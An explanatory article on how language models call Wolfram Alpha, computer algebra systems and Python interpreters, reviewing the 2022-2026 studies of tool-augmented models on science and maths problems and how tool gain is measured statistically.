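# Language Models with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreters: How They Are Tested on Science and Maths Problems

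## What happens when a language model calls a computation tool?

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Since 2022, researchers and companies have connected language models to programs that calculate exactly. The best known are the programming language Python, computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which manipulate formulas, and Wolfram Alpha, a web service that answers queries using built-in algorithms and curated data. The language model writes a query or a short program, the other program runs it, and the result goes back into the text that the model is continuing. One such request and its reply make up a tool call. To measure how much the tool helps, researchers give the same problems to a tool-augmented model, which may make tool calls, and to the bare model, which answers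 alone.

A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, including its own. When it works through a long calculation in writing (its chain of thought), each intermediate figure becomes input for the next, so an early wrong digit carries through to the end unless a later line corrects it. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if each addition is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting 50 right in a row is under 1%. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and the models of 2026 are far better than 90% at a single addition. But errors still accumulate over long calculations. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting a thousand steps right is only about 37%. Python can run a thousand steps in a fraction of a second, with no error beyond rounding.

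### An example: the entropy of a random integer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote this problem for a 2023 test of GPT-4 with tools: if a positive integer n is picked at random with probability 6/(π²n²), what is the Shannon entropy of n? Davis and Aaronson (2025) describe the test in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*.

The factor 6/π² is there to make the probabilities add up to 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. So the number 1 comes up about 61% of the time, 2 about 15%, 3 about 7%, and large numbers hardly ever. Entropy measures how unpredictable the draw is. An outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy H is the average surprise over all outcomes:

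H = Σ p(n) · log2(1/p(n))

In this problem 1/p(n) is (π²/6)·n², so the surprise of n is log2(π²/6) + 2·log2 n. The first piece is the same for every n, and since the probabilities add up to 1 it comes out of the sum unchanged. What remains is

H = log2(π²/6) + (12/π²) · Σ (log2 n)/n²

The first piece is 0.7180 and the second 1.6446, which makes 2.3626 bits. (Davis and Aaronson give 2.362, from a loop over a million terms.)

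No program can add infinitely many terms, so a loop has to stop somewhere, and this sum converges slowly. Adding up the terms p(n)·log2(1/p(n)) one after another gives:

| Terms added | Total, in bits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.761 |
| 100 | 2.260 |
| 1,000 | 2.348 |
| 10,000 | 2.361 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3626 |

After a thousand terms, the answer is wrong in the second decimal place. It takes roughly 270,000 terms before the total rounds to 2.363. Every addition is correct, and the shorter loop's output doesn't show that it stopped too early, so a person or model has to recognize this.

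With natural logarithms, the sum Σ (ln n)/n² also has a closed form: the negative of the derivative of the Riemann zeta function at 2, or about 0.93755. A computer algebra system can evaluate this to fifty digits without adding the terms one by one, so the choice of formula matters far more in this problem than the speed of the machine.

### One exchange in five steps

The first step is to interpret the problem. For the entropy question, the model has to supply the definition of Shannon entropy, account for n running to infinity, and choose a unit, since the question doesn't specify one. Natural logarithms give 1.638, which is correct in nats but wrong in bits. Davis and Aaronson's own program uses natural logarithms and converts the result to bits in its last line by dividing by the logarithm of 2. Without that division, the program would still run but would give the answer in nats.

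The model may next request a tool by outputting a specially marked request instead of ordinary prose. Its prompt lists the available tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each, and it has seen examples of tool use during training. The OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent* that a model can only propose a call, not execute it. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the default setting leaves the model to choose whether to call a tool and how often, but a developer can also require a call or forbid all of them.

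A model's decision about whether to call a tool can be wrong, like any of its other outputs. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) shows ChatGPT guessing that a string of letters is a DNA sequence but not sending it to his company's software, which could analyse it, until he typed "Use Wolfram".

Then the model writes the query or the code. A natural first attempt at the entropy would be:

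```python
from math import pi, log2

H = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    p = 6 / (pi**2 * n**2)
    H -= p * log2(p)
print(H)
```

The program uses the right definition and unit, but its loop is too short, and Python cannot detect this. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program as written, so mistakes in turning the problem into code are not caught.

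Separate software takes the model's request, runs the code in an isolated environment and collects the output. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide describes models rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works. This only helps when code fails visibly. The loop above prints 2.348 followed by more digits on the first try, so the model gets no error message to prompt a rewrite.

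Last, the model reads the result and uses it. The output arrives as more text, and the model continues from there, either with another call or with a final answer. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the whole exchange down compactly. Let x be the problem, π the model, y its words, c its code and o the output of the code interpreter CI. Then

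(y₀, c₀) ~ π( · | x)

o₀ ~ CI(c₀)

(y₁, c₁) ~ π( · | x, y₀, c₀, o₀)

and so on until the final turn. The sign ~ means "drawn from": the model's words and code are samples, and may differ from one run to the next. Each new turn depends on everything before it, so a misleading output in one turn shapes all the later ones.

The model may have to convert a program's result before it can answer the question. In a multiple-choice problem that Chen and colleagues use, two trains leave at 11 a.m., and the program finds that they meet after 2.05 hours. The answer options are clock times, so Chen and colleagues had to prompt the model a second time to convert 0.05 hours to three minutes and get 1:03 p.m. The output can also be too long. Xu and colleagues describe a cap on the output of each command, which keeps the beginning and the end and drops the middle.

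GPT-4's attempts at the entropy problem in 2023 show that a failure may have little to do with arithmetic. With Wolfram Alpha it returned no answer. With a Python interpreter it answered 0.9265, which Davis and Aaronson attributed to a sign error. The calculation supports their explanation. The two parts of the answer, 1.6446 and 0.7180, are correct and should be added, but subtracting the second from the first gives 0.9265 when enough decimals are carried. A rough check would have ruled this answer out, because all the terms of the entropy sum are positive and the first three already add up to 1.11.

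### What each kind of tool accepts and returns

Tools differ mostly in how much of the formulation they leave to the model.

| Tool | Accepts | Returns | On the entropy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram Alpha | A short question in English, or a formula | A computed result or a stored fact, as text and images | A number, if it can interpret the request |
| Computer algebra system (Mathematica, SymPy, SageMath) | A formula in exact syntax | Another formula, or a number to any chosen precision | The sum in terms of the zeta function, then its digits |
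| Python interpreter | A program, with data files if needed | Whatever the program prints or saves, or an error message | The total for as many terms as the loop contains |
| Constraint solver (Z3, for example) | Variables and the conditions they must meet | Values that meet every condition, a finding that none exist, or no verdict in the time allowed | Little use, since there are no conditions to satisfy |

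A constraint solver is especially useful for timetables and logic puzzles, where the rules are easy to state but the combinations are hard to search. The other kinds of tool overlap. For example, a Python interpreter with the SymPy library installed is also a computer algebra system, and Chen and colleagues were already using SymPy to solve equations in 2022.

From the start, language models have been able to use Wolfram's software in two ways: by sending plain English to Wolfram Alpha, or by sending code in Wolfram Language, the programming language behind Mathematica. Wolfram calls English easier and code more powerful, though the code has to be exactly right. In 2023, ChatGPT sometimes called functions that do not exist. Wolfram presents Wolfram Alpha as forgiving of messy human input, whereas Davis and Aaronson found its English interface "very brittle". Both can be true if a language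 model phrases its queries differently from the people who type into the website, but for someone relying on the combination, it is safer to assume the interface is brittle.

The clearest difference between the tools is that Wolfram Alpha supplies its own data. When Stephen Wolfram asked ChatGPT about livestock populations in January 2023, before the two systems were connected, it gave plausible but invented figures. With the plug-in in place, ChatGPT fetched the figures from Wolfram Alpha. A Python interpreter would not have helped much by itself. Oracle's *Code Interpreter*, for instance, runs in a container with no outside network access, so it could only process livestock figures from an uploaded file or ones the model typed in. Some newer environments allow restricted network access.

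### From program-aided prompting to the Foundation Tool

Two research groups published the basic idea in November 2022. In *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few solved examples in which the solution was a short Python program. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the quantities in named variables, multiplies and subtracts, but the example leaves out the answer. Codex then wrote a similar program for a new question, and Python ran the finished program once.

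On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, PAL raised accuracy from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. The gap was wider on GSM-Hard, a version of the same collection in which Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought dropped to 23.1% and PAL only to 61.2%. They also compared 25 questions with their large-number versions, and in 16 of them the written reasoning was nearly identical. So in most of that small sample, Codex set the problem up the same way and then got the arithmetic wrong.

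Program of Thoughts, from Chen and colleagues, works much the same way and beat chain of thought by about 12 percentage points on average across word problems and questions about financial reports. As a control, they also had a calculator correct the equations in an ordinary chain of thought. This raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to only 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when Codex wrote a program, so correct arithmetic alone did not account for most of the gain on these small-number problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's small effect to the rigid way it patches finished text.

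The exchange reached the public in 2023. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March, and Wolfram presented his plug-in the same day. Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python, followed on 6 July. OpenAI stopped new plug-in conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to its notice as copied in the forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Wolfram moved to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and connections. OpenAI has since reused the name "plugin" for a different system, the Plugin Directory, which Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, dates to July 2026. Results from 2023 for "GPT-4 with plug-ins" do not apply to it.

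Running Python, by contrast, became a standard feature. It is a built-in tool for OpenAI's models and for Qwen, a Chinese model family. According to Qwen's *Code interpreter* guide, the model automatically writes and runs code when a task benefits from computation. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues described another OpenAI tool that accepts any command-line instruction, so it can also run programs in other languages.

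On 23 February 2026, Wolfram introduced what he calls a Foundation Tool. One way models can reach it is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible chat program call an outside service, so the same server can work with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Wolfram's setup guide lists a tool for English queries, one that evaluates Wolfram Language code and one named WolframContext. The free cloud version keeps nothing between requests, so a user whose calculation builds on earlier results needs the local version, which keeps a session open.

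Wolfram, the seller of such a tool, argues in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* that language models are broad and human-like but imprecise and incapable of deep computation, so they need a general tool that supplies precise computation and knowledge. The announcement contains no measurements. The evidence from 2022 makes it plausible that models need help with long exact calculations. It is much less obvious that the tool has to be Wolfram's, since a Python interpreter also calculates exactly and many models already come with one. Wolfram's curated data is the stronger selling point. On its product page, the company goes further and promises "accurate computed results, not hallucinations". That can hold for the fourth step of the exchange, running the query, but the model still writes the query and the sentence that reports the result. In 2023, Wolfram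 itself advised users to check what ChatGPT had sent and what had come back.

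## What did the first tests with Wolfram Alpha and Python find in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 problems, once with the Wolfram Alpha plug-in and once with Code Interpreter, and checked all of the output by hand. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson calls the project an "adversarial collaboration", meant to test both men's preconceptions.

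Davis and Aaronson wrote the problems and the answers before either of them had used GPT-4 with a plug-in. They began testing with Wolfram Alpha on 28 June. They had nearly finished two of the three problem sets when they heard about Code Interpreter, released three days earlier, so they ran all the problems on that as well. Testing ended on 2 August. They started a new chat for each problem so that one answer could not influence the next, except for twelve short questions about maps, which shared a session. If a problem turned out to be ambiguous, they reworded it and ran it again. They dropped one problem after running it because they discovered that its answer is an open question in coding theory.

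### The problems and the scores

Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which involve many tedious steps but mostly high-school science. One is to find the mass of the chlorine gas in a prism 8 cm high, on a triangular base with sides of 5, 7 and 4 cm, at two atmospheres and the freezing point of mercury. Solving it requires calculating the area of the triangle, looking up the freezing point and applying the ideal gas law. In *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems*, an annotated collection of the outputs, Davis and Aaronson (2024) accept an answer if it is within 1% of the true value.

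Davis also wrote 53 "calculation-free" questions, which a person can answer with a map and some general knowledge. For example, could Joe and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other? (Yes, because the lake is long.) Aaronson's 20 "motivated numerical" problems are ones that someone might wonder about, such as how long it would take to hit the singularity after falling into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way (about 67 seconds).

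| Problem set | Problems | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | – |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | – |

The fractions come from partial credit and from the sorting questions, which are scored by the share of pairs in the right order. Davis and Aaronson compare the overall level to that of a middling undergraduate, but the pattern of successes and failures is unlike any student's. GPT-4 could find the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible modulo 2, but it failed on questions about eclipses.

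Neither tool was clearly better. On the arbitrary numerical set, GPT-4 fully solved five problems whichever tool it used, five only with Code Interpreter and one only with Wolfram Alpha. If the tools were equally good, the six problems solved with only one tool would still split 5–1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

The calculation-free total hides large differences between types of question:

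| Type of question | Number | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Whether two people can live at certain distances from lakes, cities or oceans | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Distances to and between rivers | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Whether three cities are in clockwise order | 12 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
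| Sorting by mass, date, duration or distance | 7 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Which satellite orbits are possible | 14 | 10 | 9 | 6.6 |

(The guessing column here adds up to 23.1, not 22.6, because Davis and Aaronson's total seems to leave out one satellite question.)

GPT-4 called Code Interpreter on only three of these 53 questions, so the Code Interpreter column is close to a score for the model alone. It called Wolfram Alpha much more often, but this doesn't seem to have helped. On the 23 questions for which Davis and Aaronson's table records a call to Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored 13.8 with Wolfram Alpha and 18.9 with Code Interpreter, which it called on only two of them. Part of the gap comes from two sorting questions that GPT-4 never answered after its Wolfram Alpha lookups failed (in one case it gave up after 40 attempts to find the date of the Hundred Years' War). Most of the rest comes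 from the clockwise questions, where luck may have played a part, since coin flips would give nine or more correct answers out of twelve about 7% of the time.

### Where the answers went wrong

Many of the failures began before any calculation. In one problem, a tetrahedron of zinc moves at 100 metres per second and a molecule of sodium chloride has the same kinetic energy. The problem asks for the difference between the molecule's speed and the speed of light, as a fraction of the speed of light. With either plug-in, GPT-4 used the school formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², which holds only at speeds far below that of light. This gave the molecule a speed about 88,000 times that of light. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 noticed that the result was impossible, but it asked the user to check the problem instead of changing the formula.

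In relativity, kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Here γ comes to about 3.9 billion, and for so large a value

1 − v/c ≈ 1/(2γ²) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰

A Python program with the right formula could still have failed. Python's ordinary numbers carry about 16 digits, so a program that calculated v and then subtracted v/c from 1 would have printed 0. Somebody has to simplify 1 − v/c algebraically before the program calculates it. Davis and Aaronson also left out a factor of two in their own answer to this problem, published 8.4 × 10⁻²¹, and corrected it in September 2024.

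The eclipse questions need no formula. In one, an astronaut stands in the Sea of Tranquility, on the side of the Moon that faces Earth, during a total solar eclipse, and looks towards the Sun. The Moon is then between Earth and the Sun, so the Sun is beneath the astronaut's feet, and the astronaut sees the ground, lit by light reflected from Earth. With both plug-ins, GPT-4 answered "The sun", as Davis reports in a comment under Aaronson's post. An exact calculator helps here only if the model first turns the scene into geometry, which GPT-4 could not do.

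Some errors came from a bad choice of method. Davis asked for the probability that two random points in a sphere of radius 10⁷ are less than 1 apart. The second point has to land in a sphere of radius 1 around the first, so, ignoring a thin layer at the edge, the probability is the ratio of the two volumes, 10⁻²¹. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 tried a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew random pairs and counted how many were close enough. It would take about 10²¹ pairs to get one hit on average, so any simulation that finishes will almost certainly return a probability of zero.

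In another problem, Joe opens a bank account with $1,000 at 5% interest and adds $500 a year, while Jim opens one with $900 at 10% and adds nothing. The task is to find when Jim's balance overtakes Joe's. The easy way is to write a short loop that updates both balances each year, which puts Jim ahead after 53 rounds, at the end of 2052. GPT-4 wrote that loop when it had Wolfram Alpha and got the right answer. Although Code Interpreter is made for running loops, GPT-4 didn't call it when it was available, and got the wrong answer by working through the years in words.

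In other cases GPT-4 set up the problem correctly and the tool worked, but GPT-4 either passed the problem to the tool in a form that got no useful reply or could not use the reply it got. Davis and Aaronson call this an interface failure. One problem was to find the distance between two stars in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun). Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in metres. GPT-4 only had to divide by 1.496 × 10¹¹, but it made eight calls without managing the conversion. Davis and Aaronson gave it 0.75 of a point.

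Aaronson and Davis (2023), in *“Motivated” Numerical Science Problems*, describe a similar failure on the probability that a random 100-digit number is prime. Around a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, so GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha the expression

(10¹⁰⁰/ln 10¹⁰⁰ − 10⁹⁹/ln 10⁹⁹) / (10¹⁰⁰ − 10⁹⁹)

This is a good approximation and works out at 0.0043. But GPT-4 didn't ask for a decimal, and Wolfram Alpha returned an exact expression full of hundred-digit integers, which GPT-4 misread as 1.01 × 10⁻²². For the random matrix, Wolfram Alpha returned a fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator. GPT-4 got the ratio right but described it as "a very small number, close to zero", when it is 0.289. When Aaronson and Davis reworded the entropy question to ask for three digits, GPT-4 requested a decimal from Wolfram Alpha and answered correctly.

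GPT-4 could also treat a correct reply from Wolfram Alpha as an error. Davis wrote a problem about the average wavelength of a beam of photons. The mathematical answer is infinity, and he warned in the question that the answer was not physically plausible. Aaronson recounts that GPT-4 set up the integral, sent it to Wolfram Alpha, received the reply that it did not converge, apologized for its supposed mistake and tried again, several times.

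The error labels suggest that interface failures caused less of the trouble than misunderstandings and wrong analysis, at least on the arbitrary numerical set, although the paper's abstract calls them a central challenge and Aaronson thought that better interfaces could bring enormous gains. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored zero on 23 of the set's 32 problems. Davis and Aaronson label eight of these "misunderstood problem" and another eight "wrong analysis", meaning that GPT-4 understood the question but set up the mathematics wrongly. The clearest interface failures are the three problems with partial credit: the stars, the photons, and the two points in a sphere, where GPT-4 had the right answer but could not get it simplified. Full marks on all three would have raised the score from 8.25 to 9. Two of the zeros, including a count of lunar eclipses, may also be interface failures, and full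 marks on those would have raised it to 11. On Aaronson's set, interface failures account for two of the five zeros, so fixing them would have made more of a difference.

These labels are rough. Davis and Aaronson say that the border between a misunderstanding and a wrong analysis is indeterminate, and they call it "reckless anthropomorphism" to apply either term to an AI system. Still, the labels fit the two problems that Marcus and Davis describe in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, which discusses the same tests. GPT-4 cannot reliably translate a word problem into a calculation, and it doesn't reliably understand how to use the tools. A better interface would fix the trouble with using the tools but not the trouble with translating word problems.

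### How much the study can show

Davis and Aaronson write that they "feel confident" that either plug-in makes GPT-4 significantly stronger on problems like these, but that they have no experimental evidence for this because they ran few tests on GPT-4 alone. The study reports the accuracy of GPT-4 with each plug-in, but it has too few results without them to measure how much they helped.

Davis and Aaronson ran only a few tests of GPT-4 without plug-ins, and these suggest, as one would expect, that the plug-ins help. On the chlorine problem, plain GPT-4 wrote down the right equations but got the volume of the prism wrong (27.7 cubic centimetres instead of 78.4). On a problem about the gravitational pull between a gold shell and a copper one, it had the right formulas, but its answer was some 8,000 times too small. A third problem, from Aaronson's set, was to find the difference between 10!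 and the estimate given by Stirling's approximation, a formula for factorials. The correct answer is about 30,104. Plain GPT-4 had the right formula and the right value of 10!, but it evaluated the formula as 476,881 instead of 3,598,696 and answered 3,151,918.53. (Aaronson and Davis also fault its subtraction, but the subtraction is right.) With either plug-in, GPT-4 got all three problems right.

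The plug-ins very likely helped with arithmetic. How much they helped over the whole set is unknown, because Davis and Aaronson ran the model without them only occasionally, and not on a random sample of problems. Some of the successes did not depend on the plug-ins. GPT-4 answered a question about lethal gravitational waves without calling either one. When asked how many memory errors cosmic rays cause in a laptop, it called Wolfram Alpha but got nothing useful back, so it made its own estimate. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved one of the 20 motivated problems without a plug-in, counting the shortest routes across a street grid.

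Chance also affects the scores, because nearly all of them rest on a single run. Aaronson and Davis accidentally ran the prime-number problem twice with Code Interpreter. The first answer was correct, but in the second run GPT-4 took the natural logarithm of 10 to be 1, and its answer was off by a factor of 2.3. Running each problem several times and taking the most frequent answer reduces this noise. Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats did this in another 2023 experiment, which Davis and Aaronson summarize on the web page for their study. They gave GPT-4 with Code Interpreter 13 first-year problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism, ran each one ten times, and got all 13 right. Their problems were probably easier as well, so repetition alone can't explain the perfect score.

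Davis and Aaronson call their test sets small and haphazard, claim no statistical validity, and say that the absolute scores are "meaningless in themselves". They argue instead for the value of close reading. They wrote the problems themselves, went through every output, and published the full text with comments. Doing this for a benchmark of thousands of problems would take a lot of work, but it lets them say where each solution went wrong. Marking only the final answers would have missed much of this. On two of the satellite questions, GPT-4 gave the right answer with both plug-ins but a wrong explanation each time. On a problem about the radioactive decay of radium, its solution with Wolfram Alpha took account of something important that Davis had overlooked.

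This method could mislead, because a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Davis and Aaronson reply that the danger is small when GPT-4 takes its answer from a tool's output, because the answer then clearly follows from the query. They add that in the numerical problems there is usually no way to reach the right number without a correct calculation. They concede that neither point covers the calculation-free questions, where a model can guess. Their reasoning seems right, so the diagnoses of the numerical failures deserve more trust than those of the eclipse and satellite failures.

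### SciBench and the opposite result

Another group published a much larger test in July 2023, with a result that looks like a contradiction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, the later conference version, collected 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They gave seven models a few worked examples and asked for a chain of thought. Then they repeated the test with Python programs in the examples, as in PAL, and took the output of each model's program as the answer. An answer within 5% counted as correct. These are the average scores on the problems without pictures:

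| Model | Chain of thought | With Python | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.36% | 43.22% | +12.86 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.99% | 19.91% | +7.92 |
| Claude 2 | 15.26% | 14.92% | −0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17% | 5.32% | −0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.60% | 1.20% | −2.40 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.40% | 5.14% | −3.26 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.45% | 28.47% | −10.98 |

Only two of the seven models scored higher with Python. The weak models mostly scored too low without it to lose much, but GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the seven without Python, lost 11 points with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo had become worse at understanding programs, but their experiment doesn't test this. GPT-4 gained 13 points with Python, but the gain would be about 9 points if measured against the 33.79% it scored without any worked examples or request for a chain of thought.

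With Wolfram Language instead of Python, Claude 2 scored 6.70 points lower than with chain of thought, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 6.17 points lower. Wang and colleagues classed 46.9% of the errors in the Wolfram tests as failures to convert a solution into code, even though their prompts included grammar rules and examples. Most attempts to convert solutions ended in syntax errors. For instance, the models used underscores in variable names, which Wolfram Language does not allow, or tried to assign a value to E, which it reserves for the base of natural logarithms.

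Python removed some errors and introduced others. In the runs with GPT-3.5, the share of errors due to calculation fell from 14.5% to 6.2%, while errors in writing the code became more common. (These shares are approximate, because another copy of GPT-3.5 sorted the errors, and people who checked 151 cases agreed with it about 81% of the time.) In one example, GPT-4 was asked for the ratio of the energy a body at 298 kelvin gives off at a wavelength of 450 nanometres to the energy it gives off at 700. With chain of thought, it used the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong. With Python, it put one wavelength in the numerator instead of the denominator, and the program returned 3.95 × 10³³ instead of 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶.

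Davis and Aaronson noticed at the time that their results with Wolfram conflicted with those of Wang and colleagues. They say that the Wolfram Alpha plug-in "certainly improved" on plain GPT-4. They attribute the difference to the interface, because Wang and colleagues wrote their own prompts, while OpenAI and Wolfram had built the plug-in for the purpose. One of Aaronson's problems, which asks how much antimatter it would take to send the International Space Station to the nearest star, shows why this could matter. GPT-4 twice tried to assign a value to E. Each time, the plug-in returned an error message and GPT-4 continued with another name, though it still got the problem wrong for other reasons. In SciBench, the model wrote its program in one go, so the same mistake would have ended the attempt. The plug-in also let GPT-4 look up a quantity in plain English instead of writing code.

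The problems also differed. SciBench consists of textbook exercises with a single numerical answer and has nothing like the calculation-free set. But the two studies may not disagree, because they tried Wolfram tools on different models. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues tested Wolfram Language with GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and two LLaMA models, but not GPT-4. Davis and Aaronson tested only GPT-4, with hardly any baseline. Both studies tested GPT-4 with Python, where SciBench reports a clear gain and Davis and Aaronson expected one. SciBench's losses with Wolfram Language are good evidence that weaker models could not write the language without feedback in 2023, but poor evidence about GPT-4 with the plug-in.

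### The retest of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model built to reason longer before answering. Davis tested it on the 105 problems within a couple of weeks. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) reports scores of 24 out of 32 on the arbitrary numerical set, 48 out of 53 on the calculation-free set and 18 out of 20 on the motivated set. He compares this performance to that of a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

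Davis doesn't say whether o1-preview had a tool, which matters a great deal for the comparison. He notes that GPT-4 now seemed to run Python by itself, and that with the plug-ins gone he knew of no way to connect it to Wolfram Alpha. He describes no tool calls by o1-preview, and some of its mistakes look like those of a model calculating in words, such as dropping a factor of π² partway through the entropy problem and miscalculating the size of an electrical force. It probably had no tool, though this evidence isn't conclusive. If so, a model with no tool in 2024 easily beat GPT-4 with either tool in 2023. That would fit the error labels from the first study, where most failures on the hardest set came from understanding and setting up the problem. A model that reasons better can make fewer of these errors without a calculator.

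The scores are probably a little generous. Davis counts o1-preview's answers to two arbitrary numerical problems as correct, though he describes mistakes in both. Problem 12 asks how far from its release point a pendulum bob lands if the cord is cut on the upswing. o1-preview had the bob moving downwards when the cord was cut. Working the problem through with that mistake gives 2.27 metres instead of 2.36, an error of about 4%, and the rule in 2023 allowed 1%. In problem 20, about two bank accounts, o1-preview was off by one. A strict marker might therefore give 22 or 23 instead of 24.

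The calculation-free score includes nine questions that Davis never ran. He tried three of the twelve clockwise questions, saw that o1-preview had found a method that works, and counted all twelve as correct. The method is the shoelace formula. With longitude as x and latitude as y, it gives the signed area of the triangle between three cities:

A = ½ [(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)]

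A positive area means that the cities run counterclockwise, and a negative area means clockwise. The formula treats the world as a flat map with an edge at 180° longitude, and Davis points out that it fails on routes that cross that edge. For San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, it gives clockwise, but the shorter route, across the Pacific, is counterclockwise. All the cities in the test are in the Western Hemisphere, so the assumption that o1-preview would get the rest right is reasonable.

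Contamination could also have raised the scores, since the problems and their answers had been online for about a year. Davis doubts that it played a large part, and the zinc and salt problem supports him. The published answer to that problem was wrong until that same September, so a model that had memorized it would have given the wrong answer, but Davis counts o1-preview's answer as right. This is only one problem, though, and o1-preview could still have seen worked solutions to others.

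Most of the remaining errors were spatial, and better arithmetic would not have prevented them. o1-preview correctly answered the four eclipse questions about an astronaut on the near side of the Moon, but gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of Earth. It assumed without checking that the circle on the globe through Cairo, Beijing and Moscow was a great circle, one that cuts the Earth in half. It treated two positively charged nuclei as attracting each other, and it did not account for the Earth turning beneath a satellite. In a problem about rotating a cube, it ignored one of the conditions that fix the cube's position.

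No one seems to have published a rerun of the 105 problems on a later model. The next mathematics test that Davis lists in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, from July 2025, used 20 different problems and three newer versions of ChatGPT.

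## How is the benefit of a tool measured?

The usual measure is the tool gain, which is the model's accuracy with the tool minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points. Both runs have to use the same model and the same problems. SciBench met this condition, but Davis and Aaronson's study had too few runs without the tool.

Running the same problems twice also shows which ones changed. The model solves some problems both times and others neither time. It may also solve a problem only with the tool (newly solved) or only without it (newly failed). If b of n problems are newly solved and c are newly failed, then

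tool gain = 100 · (b − c) / n

The measured gain is the number of problems solved only with the tool minus the number solved only without it, since problems with the same result in both runs cancel out. A small gain can therefore hide many losses, and readers need both numbers to see them.

### One gain, three possible stories

Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, gave GPT-5.5 133 problems, of which it solved 90 bare and 100 with the computer algebra system SageMath. That is a gain of 7.5 points. From these totals alone, anything between 10 newly solved with none newly failed and 43 newly solved with 33 newly failed is possible. The splits in this table are hypothetical:

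| Newly solved | Newly failed | Tool gain | 95% interval for the gain | Exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.0 to 12.0 | p = 0.002 |
| 13 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 13.3 | p = 0.02 |
| 25 | 15 | 7.5 | −1.7 to 16.8 | p = 0.15 |

McNemar's test uses only the problems whose result changed. If the tool made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. In the second row, 16 results changed, 3 of them for the worse. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 697/65,536, or about 1.1%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives p = 0.02. In the third row, 40 results changed, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would happen by chance about 15% of the time. With a net gain of ten problems, p stays below the usual threshold of 0.05 if there are five losses or fewer.

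Separate intervals for the two scores cannot tell these cases apart. For 90 and 100 correct answers out of 133, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which Snopov and Magai use) run from 59% to 75% and from 67% to 82%. They overlap, and they would be the same for every row of the table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends analysing the differences question by question instead. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller's formula for the standard error of the gain becomes

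SE = √{ [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / (n − 1) }

The intervals in the table are the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The more problems change in either direction, the wider the interval.

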